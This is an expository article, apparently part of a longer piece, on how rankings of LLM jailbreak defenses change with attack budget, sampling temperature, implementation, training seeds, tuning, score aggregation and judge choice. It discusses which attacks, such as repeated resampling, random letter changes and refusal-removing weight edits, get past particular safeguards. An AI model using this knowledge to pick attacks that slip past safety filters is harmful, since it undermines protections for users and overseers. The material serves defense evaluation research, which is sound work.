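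An error like this flattens the curve, because if all the attempts at a behavior are copies, they all fail or all succeed, and coverage is the same at one attempt as at 100. A defense like Defense X, which fails on many behaviors but only rarely on each, would look far safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues turned the randomness on and repeated the whole experiment. They now recommend checking how many of the replies to each behavior are distinct.

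### Attacks that gain from persistence

The budget also changes which of two attacks is stronger, so a tester who chooses an attack by its results at one attempt may choose the weaker one for larger budgets. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that randomly alters letters with one in which a trained model writes a misleading ending for the request. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model's attack was stronger at one attempt, but the random attack had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, the random attack succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained model's.

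Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewords the request beat one that places it in a fictional story by 64% to 32% when the rewording attack could collect up to 25 replies and the story attack only one. With at most five replies each, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. The rewording attack also ran only one search in the second comparison, down from five separate searches in the first, so the number of replies may not be the whole cause. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that the results are statistically significant.

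A test with one attempt can also hide how an attack and a defense interact. On Llama behind the WildGuard filter, the many-variants attack kept 56% of its undefended success at one attempt and the fixed form kept 53%, about the same. At 100 attempts, the many-variants attack kept 88% and the fixed form kept 61%.

### Predicting the order at budgets nobody has tested

Running thousands of attempts against every defense takes a lot of compute, and stored results only cover the attempts already made. Extrapolating from them by treating each behavior's observed success rate as its true rate can miss behaviors that rarely break. A behavior that breaks on one attempt in 200 will show no success in 100 attempts about 61% of the time, and the calculation then treats it as unbreakable, even though it would almost certainly break within 1,000 attempts.

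Feng and colleagues assume instead that the success rates of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests that remain unbroken is then approximately

$$1-\text{coverage}(N)\approx c\,N^{-\alpha},\qquad c=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so the unbroken share falls slowly. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small $\alpha$ makes the risk grow quickly, but their formula implies the reverse.)

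If two defenses follow this law with different values of $\alpha$, their curves cross once, at

$$N=\left(\frac{c_1}{c_2}\right)^{1/(\alpha_1-\alpha_2)}.$$

When that number is below 1, or larger than any attacker could afford, the order is the same at every budget that matters.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict coverage at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.7 points, compared with 12 points for the calculation from observed rates. The largest error in their 12 predictions was 6 points, so the method can't rank defenses whose coverage differs by less than that. They tested it only on models without an added defense.

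A filter might not follow the law. A beta distribution leaves no request with a success rate of exactly zero, so the predicted coverage always climbs toward 100%. But LlamaGuard-3 on Llama never let through the fixed wording of 86 behaviors, and is unlikely to do so if sent the same text another 900 times. The filter's curve then levels off below 100%, and a defense whose curve keeps rising will eventually rank below the filter, however far ahead it was at the first attempt.

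## How the implementation of a defense changes its place

A results table lists defenses by name, but testers attack one particular implementation of each. An implementation includes the defense's exact text or trained weights, the model it protects and that model's settings. Another team's implementation of the same defense can rank differently, even under the same attack with the same budget.

### A verdict that the attacker can redraw

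One such setting is the temperature, which controls how a language model picks each word of its reply. At temperature 1, the model picks words at random according to the probabilities it computes, so the same request can get a different reply each time. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely word, so repeating a request gives nearly the same reply.

Zhang and colleagues ran the protected model at each temperature against their fixed-form attack, which sends the same re-expressed text 100 times. They tested SAGE, LlamaGuard-3 and two other defenses that also ask a language model for a judgment. LLM Self Defense has the protected model judge its own finished answer in a second call. SelfDefend has a separate model, which always runs at temperature 0, judge the request.

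| Defense | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 → 83 | 98 → 86 | 97 → 74 | 95 → 81 |
| SAGE | 59 → 16 | 17 → 1 | 12 → 0 | 25 → 14 |
| LLM Self Defense | 88 → 43 | 97 → 77 | 58 → 31 | not run |
| SelfDefend | 21 → 13 | 20 → 16 | 21 → 17 | 18 → 15 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 9 → 6 | 9 → 7 | 10 → 9 | not run |

*Behaviors broken out of 100 at temperature 1, then at temperature 0, from Zhang and colleagues.*

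At temperature 1, LlamaGuard-3 has a lower count than SAGE on all three models where both ran. At temperature 0, SAGE has the lower count on Qwen and Gemma, and LlamaGuard-3 still has it on Llama-3.1-8B.

Repeating a text gains the attacker almost nothing against the filter, but it can work against SAGE, because SAGE's verdict is part of the protected model's reply. At temperature 1, the model draws a new reply for every attempt, so if it refuses a text 98 times out of 100, the attacker can keep sending that text until the model doesn't refuse. At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely verdict practically every time, so resending a text it usually refuses gains the attacker little.

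Lowering the temperature therefore has much the same effect as allowing the attacker fewer attempts. On Gemma at temperature 1, SAGE was already much the better defense against a single attempt and lost its lead only over repeated attempts. At temperature 0, 100 attempts succeed little more often than one, so the defenses rank as they do against a single attempt.

The counts are too small to prove a reversal on either model. On Gemma, SAGE's lead at temperature 0 is unlikely to be chance, since two equally good defenses would split nine behaviors 9 to 0 only about once in 256 experiments. But the counts of 12 and 10 at temperature 1 are too close to rank the defenses. On Qwen, the number of behaviors that broke under both defenses can't be determined from the totals, so a paired test could give a p-value anywhere from 0.008 to 0.17 at temperature 1 and from 0.03 to 0.07 at temperature 0.

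There is better evidence that SAGE is unusually sensitive to temperature. The undefended model also becomes harder to break at temperature 0, so Zhang and colleagues subtract that effect. If $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the counts with a defense at temperatures 1 and 0, and $U_1$ and $U_0$ are the counts without one, the extra fall due to the defense is

$$\left(1-\frac{C_0}{C_1}\right)-\left(1-\frac{U_0}{U_1}\right)=\frac{U_0}{U_1}-\frac{C_0}{C_1}.$$

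On Qwen, this comes to 82 percentage points for SAGE and 8 for SelfDefend. The difference between the two defenses is statistically clear on the three smaller models but not on Llama-3.3-70B.

The setup guarantees part of this result, because the protected model's temperature can't affect a separate model that always runs at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues reply that the setup did not determine the size of the effect. They also point to LLM Self Defense, which uses the protected model as its judge but shows a smaller extra fall than SAGE on every model where it ran. They attribute SAGE's larger fall to its single-reply design and recommend screening in a separate call with no randomness.

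A tester should use the temperature that the product uses. Running SAGE at temperature 0 because it looks better there relies on the attacker repeating the same text. An attacker who rewords the request gets a new reply each time at any temperature, and the temperature experiment didn't include that attack. In an earlier round on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 also helped little, cutting SAGE's count from 67 to 55 and leaving the success rate per attempt almost unchanged.

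### Two changes to SAGE's instructions

SAGE instructs the model to write an analysis before it refuses or helps. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, about 64% of the replies to the fixed-form attack neither opened with a refusal nor did what the attacker wanted. The model often wrote the analysis but never acted on it. Requiring it to end with a verdict seemed like an easy fix.

Zhang and colleagues tried two changes to SAGE. One kept the analysis and added a required verdict, and the other dropped the analysis and asked only for the verdict. Before the run, they recorded a prediction that both changes would strengthen SAGE, but both weakened it on all four models.

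| Protected model | Published wording | Analysis and required verdict | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69 | 83 | 84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 26 | 28 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22 | 86 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 37 | 64 |

*Behaviors broken out of 100 under the fixed-form attack, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The smallest increase, 2 behaviors on Llama-3.3-70B, could easily be chance. The largest, 64 on Qwen, is big enough to change SAGE's place in the ranking. The same attack broke 58 behaviors on Qwen behind the WildGuard filter, which is 36 more than with SAGE's published wording but 28 fewer than with SAGE when a verdict is required. These counts come from separate rounds, but the shifts between rounds are far too small to explain a difference this large.

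A tester could not have found the better of the two new wordings by trying them on one model, because the required verdict did more damage on Qwen, while the verdict without analysis did more on Gemma and Llama-3.3-70B.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAGE works by letting the model deliberate in its own way, and that scripting the deliberation makes it less effective. They arrived at this explanation after their prediction failed, and it rests on two alternative wordings, so it needs to be tested separately. Whether or not the explanation is right, a team that paraphrases a prompt-based defense, or adapts it to fit its own software, may be testing a much weaker defense under the same name.

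### The same filter with a cleaning step

Implementation details also matter for filters. Zhang and colleagues ran the published version of LlamaGuard-3 on Llama-3.1-8B, then added a step that first standardizes capitalization, spacing and special characters. With this step, the many-variants attack broke 23 behaviors instead of 16, while the fixed form broke 6 instead of 13.

On these figures, the plain filter is better against one attack and the cleaned version is better against the other. This is weak evidence of a reversal, because each difference is only 7 behaviors and again spans separate rounds. But the cleaning step could plausibly backfire, because the system also passes the cleaned text to the protected model, which can then read the attacker's odd spelling more easily. With no filter, cleaning raised the success rate of the many-variants attack from 11.32% to 14.98% per attempt.

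Zhang and colleagues disclose several other choices that another team might make differently. Their software blocks a request if it can't read the filter's verdict, whereas a product built for convenience might let the request through. Every verdict was readable in the cells they report. They capped Gemma's replies at 3,072 tokens, or word pieces, and the other models' at 16,384, and they ran Llama-3.3-70B with its weights stored at lower precision. The small flaw in their first version of the fixed-form attack shifted SAGE's count by about as much as several of the gaps that a reader might use to rank defenses.

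### The model behind the defense

Without a defense, the four models in the temperature experiment were almost equally easy to break at temperature 1, with counts from 95 to 98. With SAGE, the counts ranged from 12 to 59. Under SAGE, Qwen and Gemma opened with a refusal in 97.3% of their replies, Llama-3.3-70B in 69.5% and Llama-3.1-8B in 33.3%. SAGE instructs the model to act on its own judgment, and the models differ in how often they do.

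A defense with a separate judge performs more consistently across protected models. In a separate round, SelfDefend blocked between 81.4% and 82.0% of attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen and Gemma. LLM Self Defense, which uses the protected model as its judge, blocked 56.4%, 18.8% and 73.7% on the same models, respectively. Which kind of defense looks better can therefore depend on the protected model. In the temperature experiment, SAGE is 38 behaviors worse than SelfDefend on Llama-3.1-8B and 9 better on Gemma, although the lead on Gemma is less certain.

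Defenses that retrain a model also work better on some models than on others. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) tested several that change a model's internal representations, using 1,900 attacks optimized on other models. On Llama-3-8B, RMU and RepBend each let through 1.0% of the attacks, so a benchmark that used only that model would have ranked them equally. On Mistral-7B, RepBend let through 1.9% and RMU 33.9%, hardly better than the 36% for the undefended model.

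In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made the widest comparison of this kind. They trained seven defenses on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edit a model's weights so that it stops refusing. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and combines resistance to the attacks with the quality of the model's ordinary answers.

INSEP is their own defense. Of the six existing ones, ReFAT, ART and AMRA target this kind of weight editing. Representation Rerouting (RR) is the training method behind Circuit Breakers. LAT is adversarial training on a model's internal activations, and Booster protects against harmful retraining.

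| Defense | Highest place among the six | Lowest place among the six |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 1st on Llama-3.2-1B (0.766) and Phi-4 (0.669) | 6th on Qwen3-14B (0.326) |
| LAT | 1st on OLMo-2-1B (0.620) and OLMo-2-13B (0.710) | 6th on Llama-3.2-1B (0.087) |
| Booster | 1st on Gemma-2-2B (0.699) | 6th on Mistral-7B (0.039) |
| ART | 1st on Mistral-7B (0.614) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.607) | 5th on Qwen3-14B (0.370) |
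| AMRA | 1st on Qwen3-14B (0.567) | 6th on three models (lowest score 0.083) |
| ReFAT | 4th on three models (highest score 0.512) | 6th on Qwen2.5-7B (0.292) |

*Places worked out from the scores of Brugere and colleagues. AMRA has no score on Phi-4.*

Five of the six existing defenses come first on at least one model, and four of those five come last on another. Some first places are nearly ties, such as AMRA's 0.567 against LAT's 0.564 on Qwen3-14B, but others are not close. RR beats LAT by 0.68 on Llama-3.2-1B, while LAT beats RR by 0.17 on OLMo-2-13B. Each of the six also scores lower than no defense on at least two of the eight models.

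### Training the same defense again

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training a defense, such as the order of the examples. Runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different models. Brugere and colleagues trained every defense with three seeds and reported the average score with its standard error. On Qwen2.5-7B, RR scored almost the same with each seed (0.459 ± 0.003), while AMRA's scores varied widely (0.416 ± 0.197).

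That standard error implies very different copies. The deviations of three scores from their mean add up to zero, and if $s$ is the standard error, their squares add up to $6s^2$. The highest deviation, $m$, then has to satisfy

$$6s^2\le m^2+m^2+(2m)^2=6m^2,\qquad\text{so } m\ge s,$$

because the sum of squares is greatest when two of the scores share the highest value. The best of three copies is therefore at least one standard error above the mean, and by the same argument the worst is at least one below it.

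So AMRA's best copy scored at least 0.613 and its worst at most 0.219. The best is above the average of every other existing defense on that model, which range from ReFAT's 0.291 to ART's 0.607, and the worst is below all of them. A team that trained AMRA only once could have ranked it anywhere from first to last of the six without making a mistake.

Developers rarely check for this instability. Brugere and colleagues list eight earlier evaluations by the developers of such defenses, and only the one for LAT used more than one training seed. Not every defense is unstable. When Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP for another experiment, with the same settings and three seeds, its score changed only from 0.864 to 0.878.

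### Default settings and tuned ones

A defense also has settings that its user must choose, such as how strongly to train for safety relative to ordinary helpfulness. Testers often use the developers' defaults. On Qwen2.5-7B with default settings, RR's 0.459 was slightly below the undefended model's 0.471. Most of RR's results were nearly identical to the undefended model's, so the training seems to have had almost no effect.

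Brugere and colleagues then ran an automatic search over the settings of five defenses, training 100 versions of each. Testing every version fully would have been impractical, so the search used a score based on answer quality, general knowledge and two of the five attacks. They gave the full test to the top three versions of each defense.

| Defense | Default settings | Search's top choice | Best of the top three |
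|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.949 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

*Scores on Qwen2.5-7B, from Brugere and colleagues. Default scores average three seeds, and tuned scores use one.*

Tuning moves RR from fourth of the six existing defenses to first of the four that went through the search. ART drops from first to third of those four, although its score also improves. The tuned scores of RR, AMRA and ART are within 0.033 of each other. Each comes from a single seed, and given how much AMRA varied between seeds, the differences are too small to establish an order.

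The result also depends on which tuned version a tester reports. The version of RR that the search ranked first scored 0.476, barely above the default, while the version ranked third scored 0.763. A tester who reported the top-ranked version would have concluded that tuning hardly helped RR. Picking the best of three after the full test avoids that mistake, but it tends to inflate the winner's score because the same test is used for both selection and scoring. The winning version of RR still failed badly against one of the five attacks.

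Unequal tuning is a bigger danger than either of these. Among the existing defenses, the highest score at default settings is ART's 0.607, but RR, AMRA and ART all score at least 0.730 after tuning. The developers of any of these three could have tuned their own defense, run the other five at their defaults, and published a table with their own well ahead.

Brugere and colleagues rank their own defense, INSEP, first, so the same suspicion applies to them, but several facts count in their favor. They gave each tuned defense 100 trials, they didn't take INSEP's defaults from the search, and INSEP's default score is higher than any rival's tuned score. INSEP also ranks first on all eight models, though its lead over ART on Mistral-7B is only 0.015.

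INSEP's developers chose its training data by comparing results on one of the eight models, whereas the rivals ran at default settings that their own developers had chosen for other tests. The attackers' sample requests also largely overlapped INSEP's training data, and no attack re-optimized its search against the finished defense. In a further test on Llama-3.2-1B, attackers could choose among five places in the request at which to read the model's internal signals. INSEP's worst harm score, on a scale where 1 is complete failure, rose to 0.328, from 0.146 in the main test. Training INSEP to cover all five places lowered it to 0.133. There is good evidence that INSEP beats its rivals at the settings tested, but its margin over well-tuned rivals under tailored attacks is unknown.

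Sometimes a setting changes a defense's usefulness but not its security. AnchorRep trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful requests differ from another model's, and one weight controls how strongly training pushes them apart. Wertheizer and colleagues tried four values of this weight on Mistral-7B. At most 2% of attacks succeeded at any value, but the refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 4 percentage points at the value they chose and by 32, 49 and 76 points at the others. They selected the weight separately for each model. A team that reused Mistral's value on a new model could get a defense that is just as secure but refuses too many harmless requests to be useful.

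### A released model and a retrained copy

A team can test a trained defense by downloading the developers' released model or by following their recipe to train a copy. The released model is the right one to test if people are going to use that model. However, it is a single outcome of the recipe, with one seed and with settings that suited one protected model. A retrained copy shows whether the recipe works when another team follows it, but a poor result may be that team's fault.

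Brugere and colleagues retrained every defense instead of using released models. Their low default score for RR therefore shows how the recipe performs on Qwen2.5-7B with its published settings. It is weak evidence about the released Circuit Breakers models, which are built on other base models.

Copies of one method can differ greatly in the quality of their answers. In tests by Brugere and colleagues, 99% of the answers from RR versions of Qwen2.5-7B were well-formed text, compared with only 62% from RR versions of Mistral-7B. Wertheizer and colleagues found that Circuit Breakers produced gibberish in 22.1% of its answers to harmless requests on Mistral-7B and 77.1% on Llama-3-8B. The two studies used different questions and ways of detecting bad text, so their figures for Mistral-7B aren't directly comparable.

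An implementation that makes the model produce gibberish can improve a defense's rank, because gibberish contains no usable instructions and is scored as safe in a test that counts only successful attacks. On Llama-3-8B, none of the 1,900 transferred attacks succeeded against Circuit Breakers, the best result of the five defenses. An implementation that damaged the model less might have let a few attacks through and ranked lower.

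## How scoring and averaging turn results into a ranking

Running every attack against every defense produces a grid of results. To turn the grid into a ranking, someone has to decide what counts as a success and how to combine the results of different attacks. These decisions can change which defense ranks first, even if the attacks and defenses stay the same.

### Two defenses with nearly the same average

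Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and its six rivals on Qwen2.5-7B against four weight edits and one inference-time attack. A classifier rated how far the replies complied with harmful requests, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully).

| Defense | Edit 1 | Edit 2 | Edit 3 | Edit 4 | Inference | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMRA | 0.046 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.117 |
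| INSEP | 0.056 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.171 |
| ART | 0.374 | 0.160 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.351 | 0.598 |
| LAT | 0.109 | 0.608 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.355 | 0.862 |
| Booster | 0.171 | 0.432 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.382 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.576 | 0.801 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.504 | 0.847 |
| RR | 0.582 | 0.797 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.517 | 0.909 |
| ReFAT | 0.769 | 0.734 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.847 |

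*Harm scores on Qwen2.5-7B, from Brugere and colleagues. Lower is better. The last two columns follow from the others.*

ART and LAT have almost the same mean (0.351 and 0.355). ART has a clearly lower maximum, but LAT has the lower score under three of the five attacks and the lower median (0.192 against 0.321). A tester who counts wins would therefore choose LAT, while one who compares worst results would choose ART.

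The order on the mean depends on which attacks are in the list. If $w_1$ to $w_5$ are the weights given to the five attacks, ART's average minus LAT's is

$$0.265\,w_1-0.448\,w_2+0.129\,w_3-0.264\,w_4+0.300\,w_5,$$

and LAT wins whenever this is positive. With equal weights it is −0.004. Without Edit 4, LAT wins by 0.228 to 0.289. If Edit 1 counts twice, as it would in a benchmark that included two nearly identical versions of it, LAT wins by 0.314 to 0.355.

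Counting each attack equally is also a choice, and it gives weight editing four fifths of the total because the study happened to include four ways of doing it. Three of those four start from the same estimate of what to remove from the model. If weight editing and the inference-time attack each counted for half, LAT would win easily, 0.222 to 0.333.

### Breadth and exposure

Brugere and colleagues call mean harm a measure of breadth and maximum harm a measure of exposure. The mean is the expected harm from an attacker who picks one of the five attacks at random. It suits a product whose users try different attacks without knowing which works best, although the mean should then weight each attack by how often people use it. The maximum is the harm from an attacker who knows which of the five works best against that defense.

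In an appendix, they use the maximum instead of the mean to recompute their overall score, which combines harm with the quality of ordinary answers.

| Defense | Score with mean harm | Score with maximum harm |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
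| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

*Averages over eight models, or seven for AMRA, from Brugere and colleagues. Higher is better.*

When the maximum replaces the mean, INSEP stays first, but 8 of the 15 pairs among the six existing defenses change order. LAT falls from third of the six to last, and AMRA rises from last to second. ReFAT and AMRA are worse than no defense on the mean but better on the maximum. Some of the gaps are tiny, such as AMRA's 0.326 against RR's 0.323, but LAT loses 58% of its score, compared with 7% for INSEP.

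Leaving out the inference-time attack while keeping the mean has a smaller effect. ART moves ahead of RR and AMRA moves ahead of ReFAT, each by less than 0.02. On Mistral-7B, ART also moves ahead of INSEP, 0.621 to 0.615, but this difference is within the variation between training runs.

The study's main table uses the mean, although the maximum better fits its threat model, in which the attacker has the model's weights and unlimited computing time. Using the mean instead of the maximum makes little difference to INSEP's rank but greatly changes the order of the defenses below it.

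*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) contains a similar reversal. It tested five defenses against 13 jailbreaks and reported how much each defense reduced each attack's success rate. Multiplying the undefended rate by the share that remains gives the success rate with the defense in place. On Mistral-7B, Hidden State Guard, a filter that reads the model's internal states, leaves an average attack success rate of about 7%, compared with 17% for Circuit Breakers. But its highest rate is about 52%, under an attack that spreads the request over several turns of conversation, while the highest for Circuit Breakers is 42.5%. Hidden State Guard is therefore the better defense against an attack picked at random from the list, but not against an attacker who can choose the most effective one.

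The maximum has its own weakness because it depends on a single cell for each defense. With 40 test cases and a true success rate of 50%, a measured rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Suppose six attacks each truly succeed 50% of the time against defense A, while against defense B one attack truly succeeds 55% of the time and the other five 10%. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will average about 60% for A and 55% for B, so the test will usually rank B first even though A is slightly better. Attacks run on the same cases tend to share some of their errors, which reduces this bias.

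### When one defense is better under every attack

One defense dominates another if no attack succeeds more often against it and at least one succeeds less often. The dominant defense can't rank behind the other on any weighted average, or on the median or maximum success rate. But if the other defense does better under at least one attack, a tester can put it ahead on a weighted average by giving that attack enough weight.

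In the grid for Qwen2.5-7B, one defense dominates the other in 10 of the 21 pairs. INSEP dominates ART, Booster, RR and ReFAT, but not LAT, which has lower harm under the inference-time attack (0.002 versus 0.022). ART and LAT each beat the other under at least one attack, so the data alone can't rank them. LAT dominates RR, but its lead under one of the five attacks is only 0.006 and could disappear if the experiment were repeated.

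Even if one defense dominates another on every attack in the grid, it may do worse against a combination of those attacks, which the grid may not include. Suppose a benchmark has 100 requests and two attacks. Against defense A, attack 1 succeeds on ten requests and attack 2 on ten different ones. Against defense B, both attacks succeed on the same 15. A dominates B because each attack succeeds 10% of the time against A and 15% against B. But an attacker who tries both attacks on every request succeeds on 20 requests against A and 15 against B.

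The tester can't calculate this from the success rates, because they don't show which requests each attack succeeded on. The combined attack therefore needs its own row, which takes no new experiments if the tester has kept the result for each request. The same problem affects ART and LAT. An attacker who could try each request on all five attacked versions of the model would get average harm of at least 0.598 against ART and at least 0.862 against LAT, but the actual average could be close to 1 for either defense.

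### Letting a game choose the weights

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposes treating the results as a game between two players to set weights that keep duplicated tests from affecting the average. When the method is applied to a grid of defenses and attacks, one player chooses a defense to keep harm low, and the other chooses an attack to make it high. Each may choose at random, with any probabilities. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own probabilities. The attacking player's probabilities become the weights for the average. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads the probabilities most evenly.

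If a benchmark includes the same attack twice, the attacking player gains nothing from the copy, so the two copies share the original's weight and every defense keeps its score. Weak attacks also lose their influence, since the attacking player has no reason to choose an attack that works badly against all the good defenses. Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers can include every test they have without biasing the result.

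When only ART and LAT are compared, Edit 4 gets all the weight because it does the most harm to both, and ART wins by 0.598 to 0.862. Counting Edit 1 twice, or ten times, doesn't change this result.

With all seven defenses in the game, the outcome is different. The defending player now mixes AMRA and INSEP, which have by far the lowest harm. AMRA's worst result is under the inference-time attack and INSEP's is under Edit 4, so the attacking player mixes those two, with weights of about 0.56 and 0.44. The weighted averages for the other two defenses are then

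$$\text{ART: }0.44(0.598)+0.56(0.302)\approx0.43,\qquad \text{LAT: }0.44(0.862)+0.56(0.002)\approx0.38.$$

LAT now ranks above ART. If AMRA is removed from the pool, Edit 4 gets all the weight again and ART ranks above LAT again. With the game, duplicated attacks no longer affect the ranking, but the order of two defenses now depends on whether a third is in the pool. A developer could exploit this by adding a defense that nobody intends to use.

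The game also assumes that the attacker chooses without knowing which defense the other player has drawn. Real attackers can usually choose after the buyer has installed a defense, so the plain maximum models them better. Duplicating an attack doesn't change the maximum either, and the maximum doesn't depend on the other defenses.

### Low harm from a broken model

AMRA ranks first in the harm table on both the mean and the maximum, and it dominates ART, Booster and ReFAT. But only 53.8% of its answers were well-formed text, only 52.7% directly addressed the question, and it refused 33% of harmless requests. A test that measures only harm counts such answers as safe, as it does the gibberish from Circuit Breakers. Xu and colleagues make the same point about a trivial defense that always produces safe-looking but uninformative text.

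On six of the eight models that Brugere and colleagues study, at least one defense has lower mean harm than INSEP, and they attribute every case to damage to the model. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, LAT has harm of only 0.003 but refuses 87% of harmless requests.

Their answer is a composite score that multiplies safety by usefulness:

$$(1-\text{harm})\times\min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal})\times\min\!\left(1,\frac{\text{knowledge}}{\text{knowledge}_{\text{none}}}\right).$$

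Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and the formula compares it with the undefended model's accuracy. The formula uses the lowest of the three quality measures so that a model can't make up for incoherent answers by never refusing.

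AMRA's score is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848, or about 0.42. ART's is 0.649 × 0.942 × 0.994, or about 0.61. AMRA falls from first to seventh of the eight rows, below the undefended model, which scores 0.47.

ART also leads LAT on the composite, 0.607 to 0.517, because LAT's directness is 0.833 while the lowest of ART's three measures is 0.942. ART stays ahead without Edit 4, and also when Edit 1 counts twice. The difference in answer quality is a firmer reason to prefer ART than the 0.004 difference in mean harm.

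Multiplication still lets a defense make up for low quality with low harm. On Mistral-7B, RR has a maximum harm of 0.013, but only about 62% of its answers are well-formed. INSEP has a maximum harm of 0.373 and scores 0.940 on its weakest quality measure. The composite based on maximum harm ranks RR first, by 0.581 to 0.559, though few companies could sell a chatbot that produces broken text more than a third of the time. A rule that excluded any defense scoring below 0.9 on quality, then ranked the rest by maximum harm, would put INSEP first. Both the rule's cutoff and the composite's weighting of harm against quality are arbitrary.

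### When two judges rank the defenses differently

Every harm score or success count depends on a judge. Judges make mistakes, but not all of them threaten the ranking. Let $S$ be the true success rate, $m$ the share of real successes that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. The measured rate is $S(1-m)+(1-S)f$, so if $m$ and $f$ are the same for defenses A and B, the measured difference is

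$$(S_A-S_B)(1-m-f).$$

The gap between the defenses' scores shrinks, but their order stays the same as long as $m+f$ is below 1. The ranking can change when a judge's error rates differ between defenses.

Zhang and colleagues had two judges score the same 310,000 replies, from 31 combinations of model, defense and attack. The main judge was GPT-5 mini, instructed to count a reply as a success only if it carried out the harmful task, and the other was WildGuard, used here to label replies instead of requests. The judges agreed on 87.6% of the replies, but most attempts fail, so judges can often agree by chance. Two judges that each picked a random 10% of replies as successes would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its median across the 31 combinations was 0.409.

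Some pairs of defenses do change order:

| Model and attack | Defense | GPT-5 mini | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, many variants | SemanticSmooth | 67 | 98 |
| | WildGuard filter | 78 | 86 |
| Gemma-2-9B, many variants | SemanticSmooth | 41 | 99 |
| | None | 62 | 70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, fixed form | SemanticSmooth | 54 | 94 |
| | None | 97 | 93 |

*Behaviors broken out of 100 according to each judge, from Zhang and colleagues.*

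On Llama, SemanticSmooth is 11 behaviors better than the WildGuard filter according to one judge and 12 worse according to the other. On Gemma, it prevents 21 of the many-variants attack's successes by one judge's scores but adds 29 by the other's. Under the fixed-form attack, the judges differ by 40 behaviors on SemanticSmooth, enough to change whether it counts as a substantial defense or none.

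Zhang and colleagues explain that SemanticSmooth's output often restates the request, and that WildGuard reacts to the harmful intent in the restatement even if the model hasn't helped. Such an error affects some defenses more than others. The explanation is plausible, and it favors GPT-5 mini as the judge. Another drawback of using WildGuard as a judge is that it is also part of one of the defenses being judged.

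The evidence for GPT-5 mini is limited too. Its labels for 100 replies matched one researcher's with a kappa of 0.68, but none of those replies came from the four models in the study or from a repeated-attempt attack.

The study's main reversal appears whether the judge is GPT-5 mini or WildGuard. On Llama, with WildGuard as the judge, the many-variants attack breaks 12 behaviors under SAGE and 25 under LlamaGuard-3, while the fixed form breaks 72 under SAGE and 13 under LlamaGuard-3.

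### Small judging errors and many attempts

Coverage magnifies a judge's false alarms because a single false alarm is enough to count a behavior as broken. For SAGE on Llama under the many-variants attack, switching from one judge to the other raised the success rate per attempt by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from 0.03% to 0.12%, but raised the number of broken behaviors from 3 to 12.

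The ranking can also depend on how harmful a reply must be to count as a successful attack. Zhang and colleagues graded successful replies by severity, from those that only touched on the harmful task to those that gave specific, usable help. When they counted only usable help, SAGE's failures under the fixed form fell from 67 behaviors to 24 on Llama, from 22 to 8 on Qwen, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma. LlamaGuard-3 would probably still rank ahead of SAGE on Llama, since it failed on only 13 behaviors at the looser threshold and can't fail on more at the stricter one. It failed on 14 behaviors each on Qwen and Gemma at the looser threshold, but without its counts at the stricter one, we can't tell which defense would rank first on those models.

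Hand-checking shows how errors can pile up on one defense. Brugere and colleagues compared a list of typical refusal phrases with a language-model judge, using replies from Llama-3.2-1B to 500 harmful requests, and read every reply on which the two disagreed. The judge had marked 37 harmful replies from INSEP as refusals, but none from ART. The phrase list had missed 163 evasive replies from ART and only 3 from INSEP. By the phrase list, INSEP refused 340 requests and ART 8. By the judge, the numbers were 392 and 186. INSEP leads either way, but a defense ranked between them could change places with ART. (The harm scores in this study come from a different classifier.)

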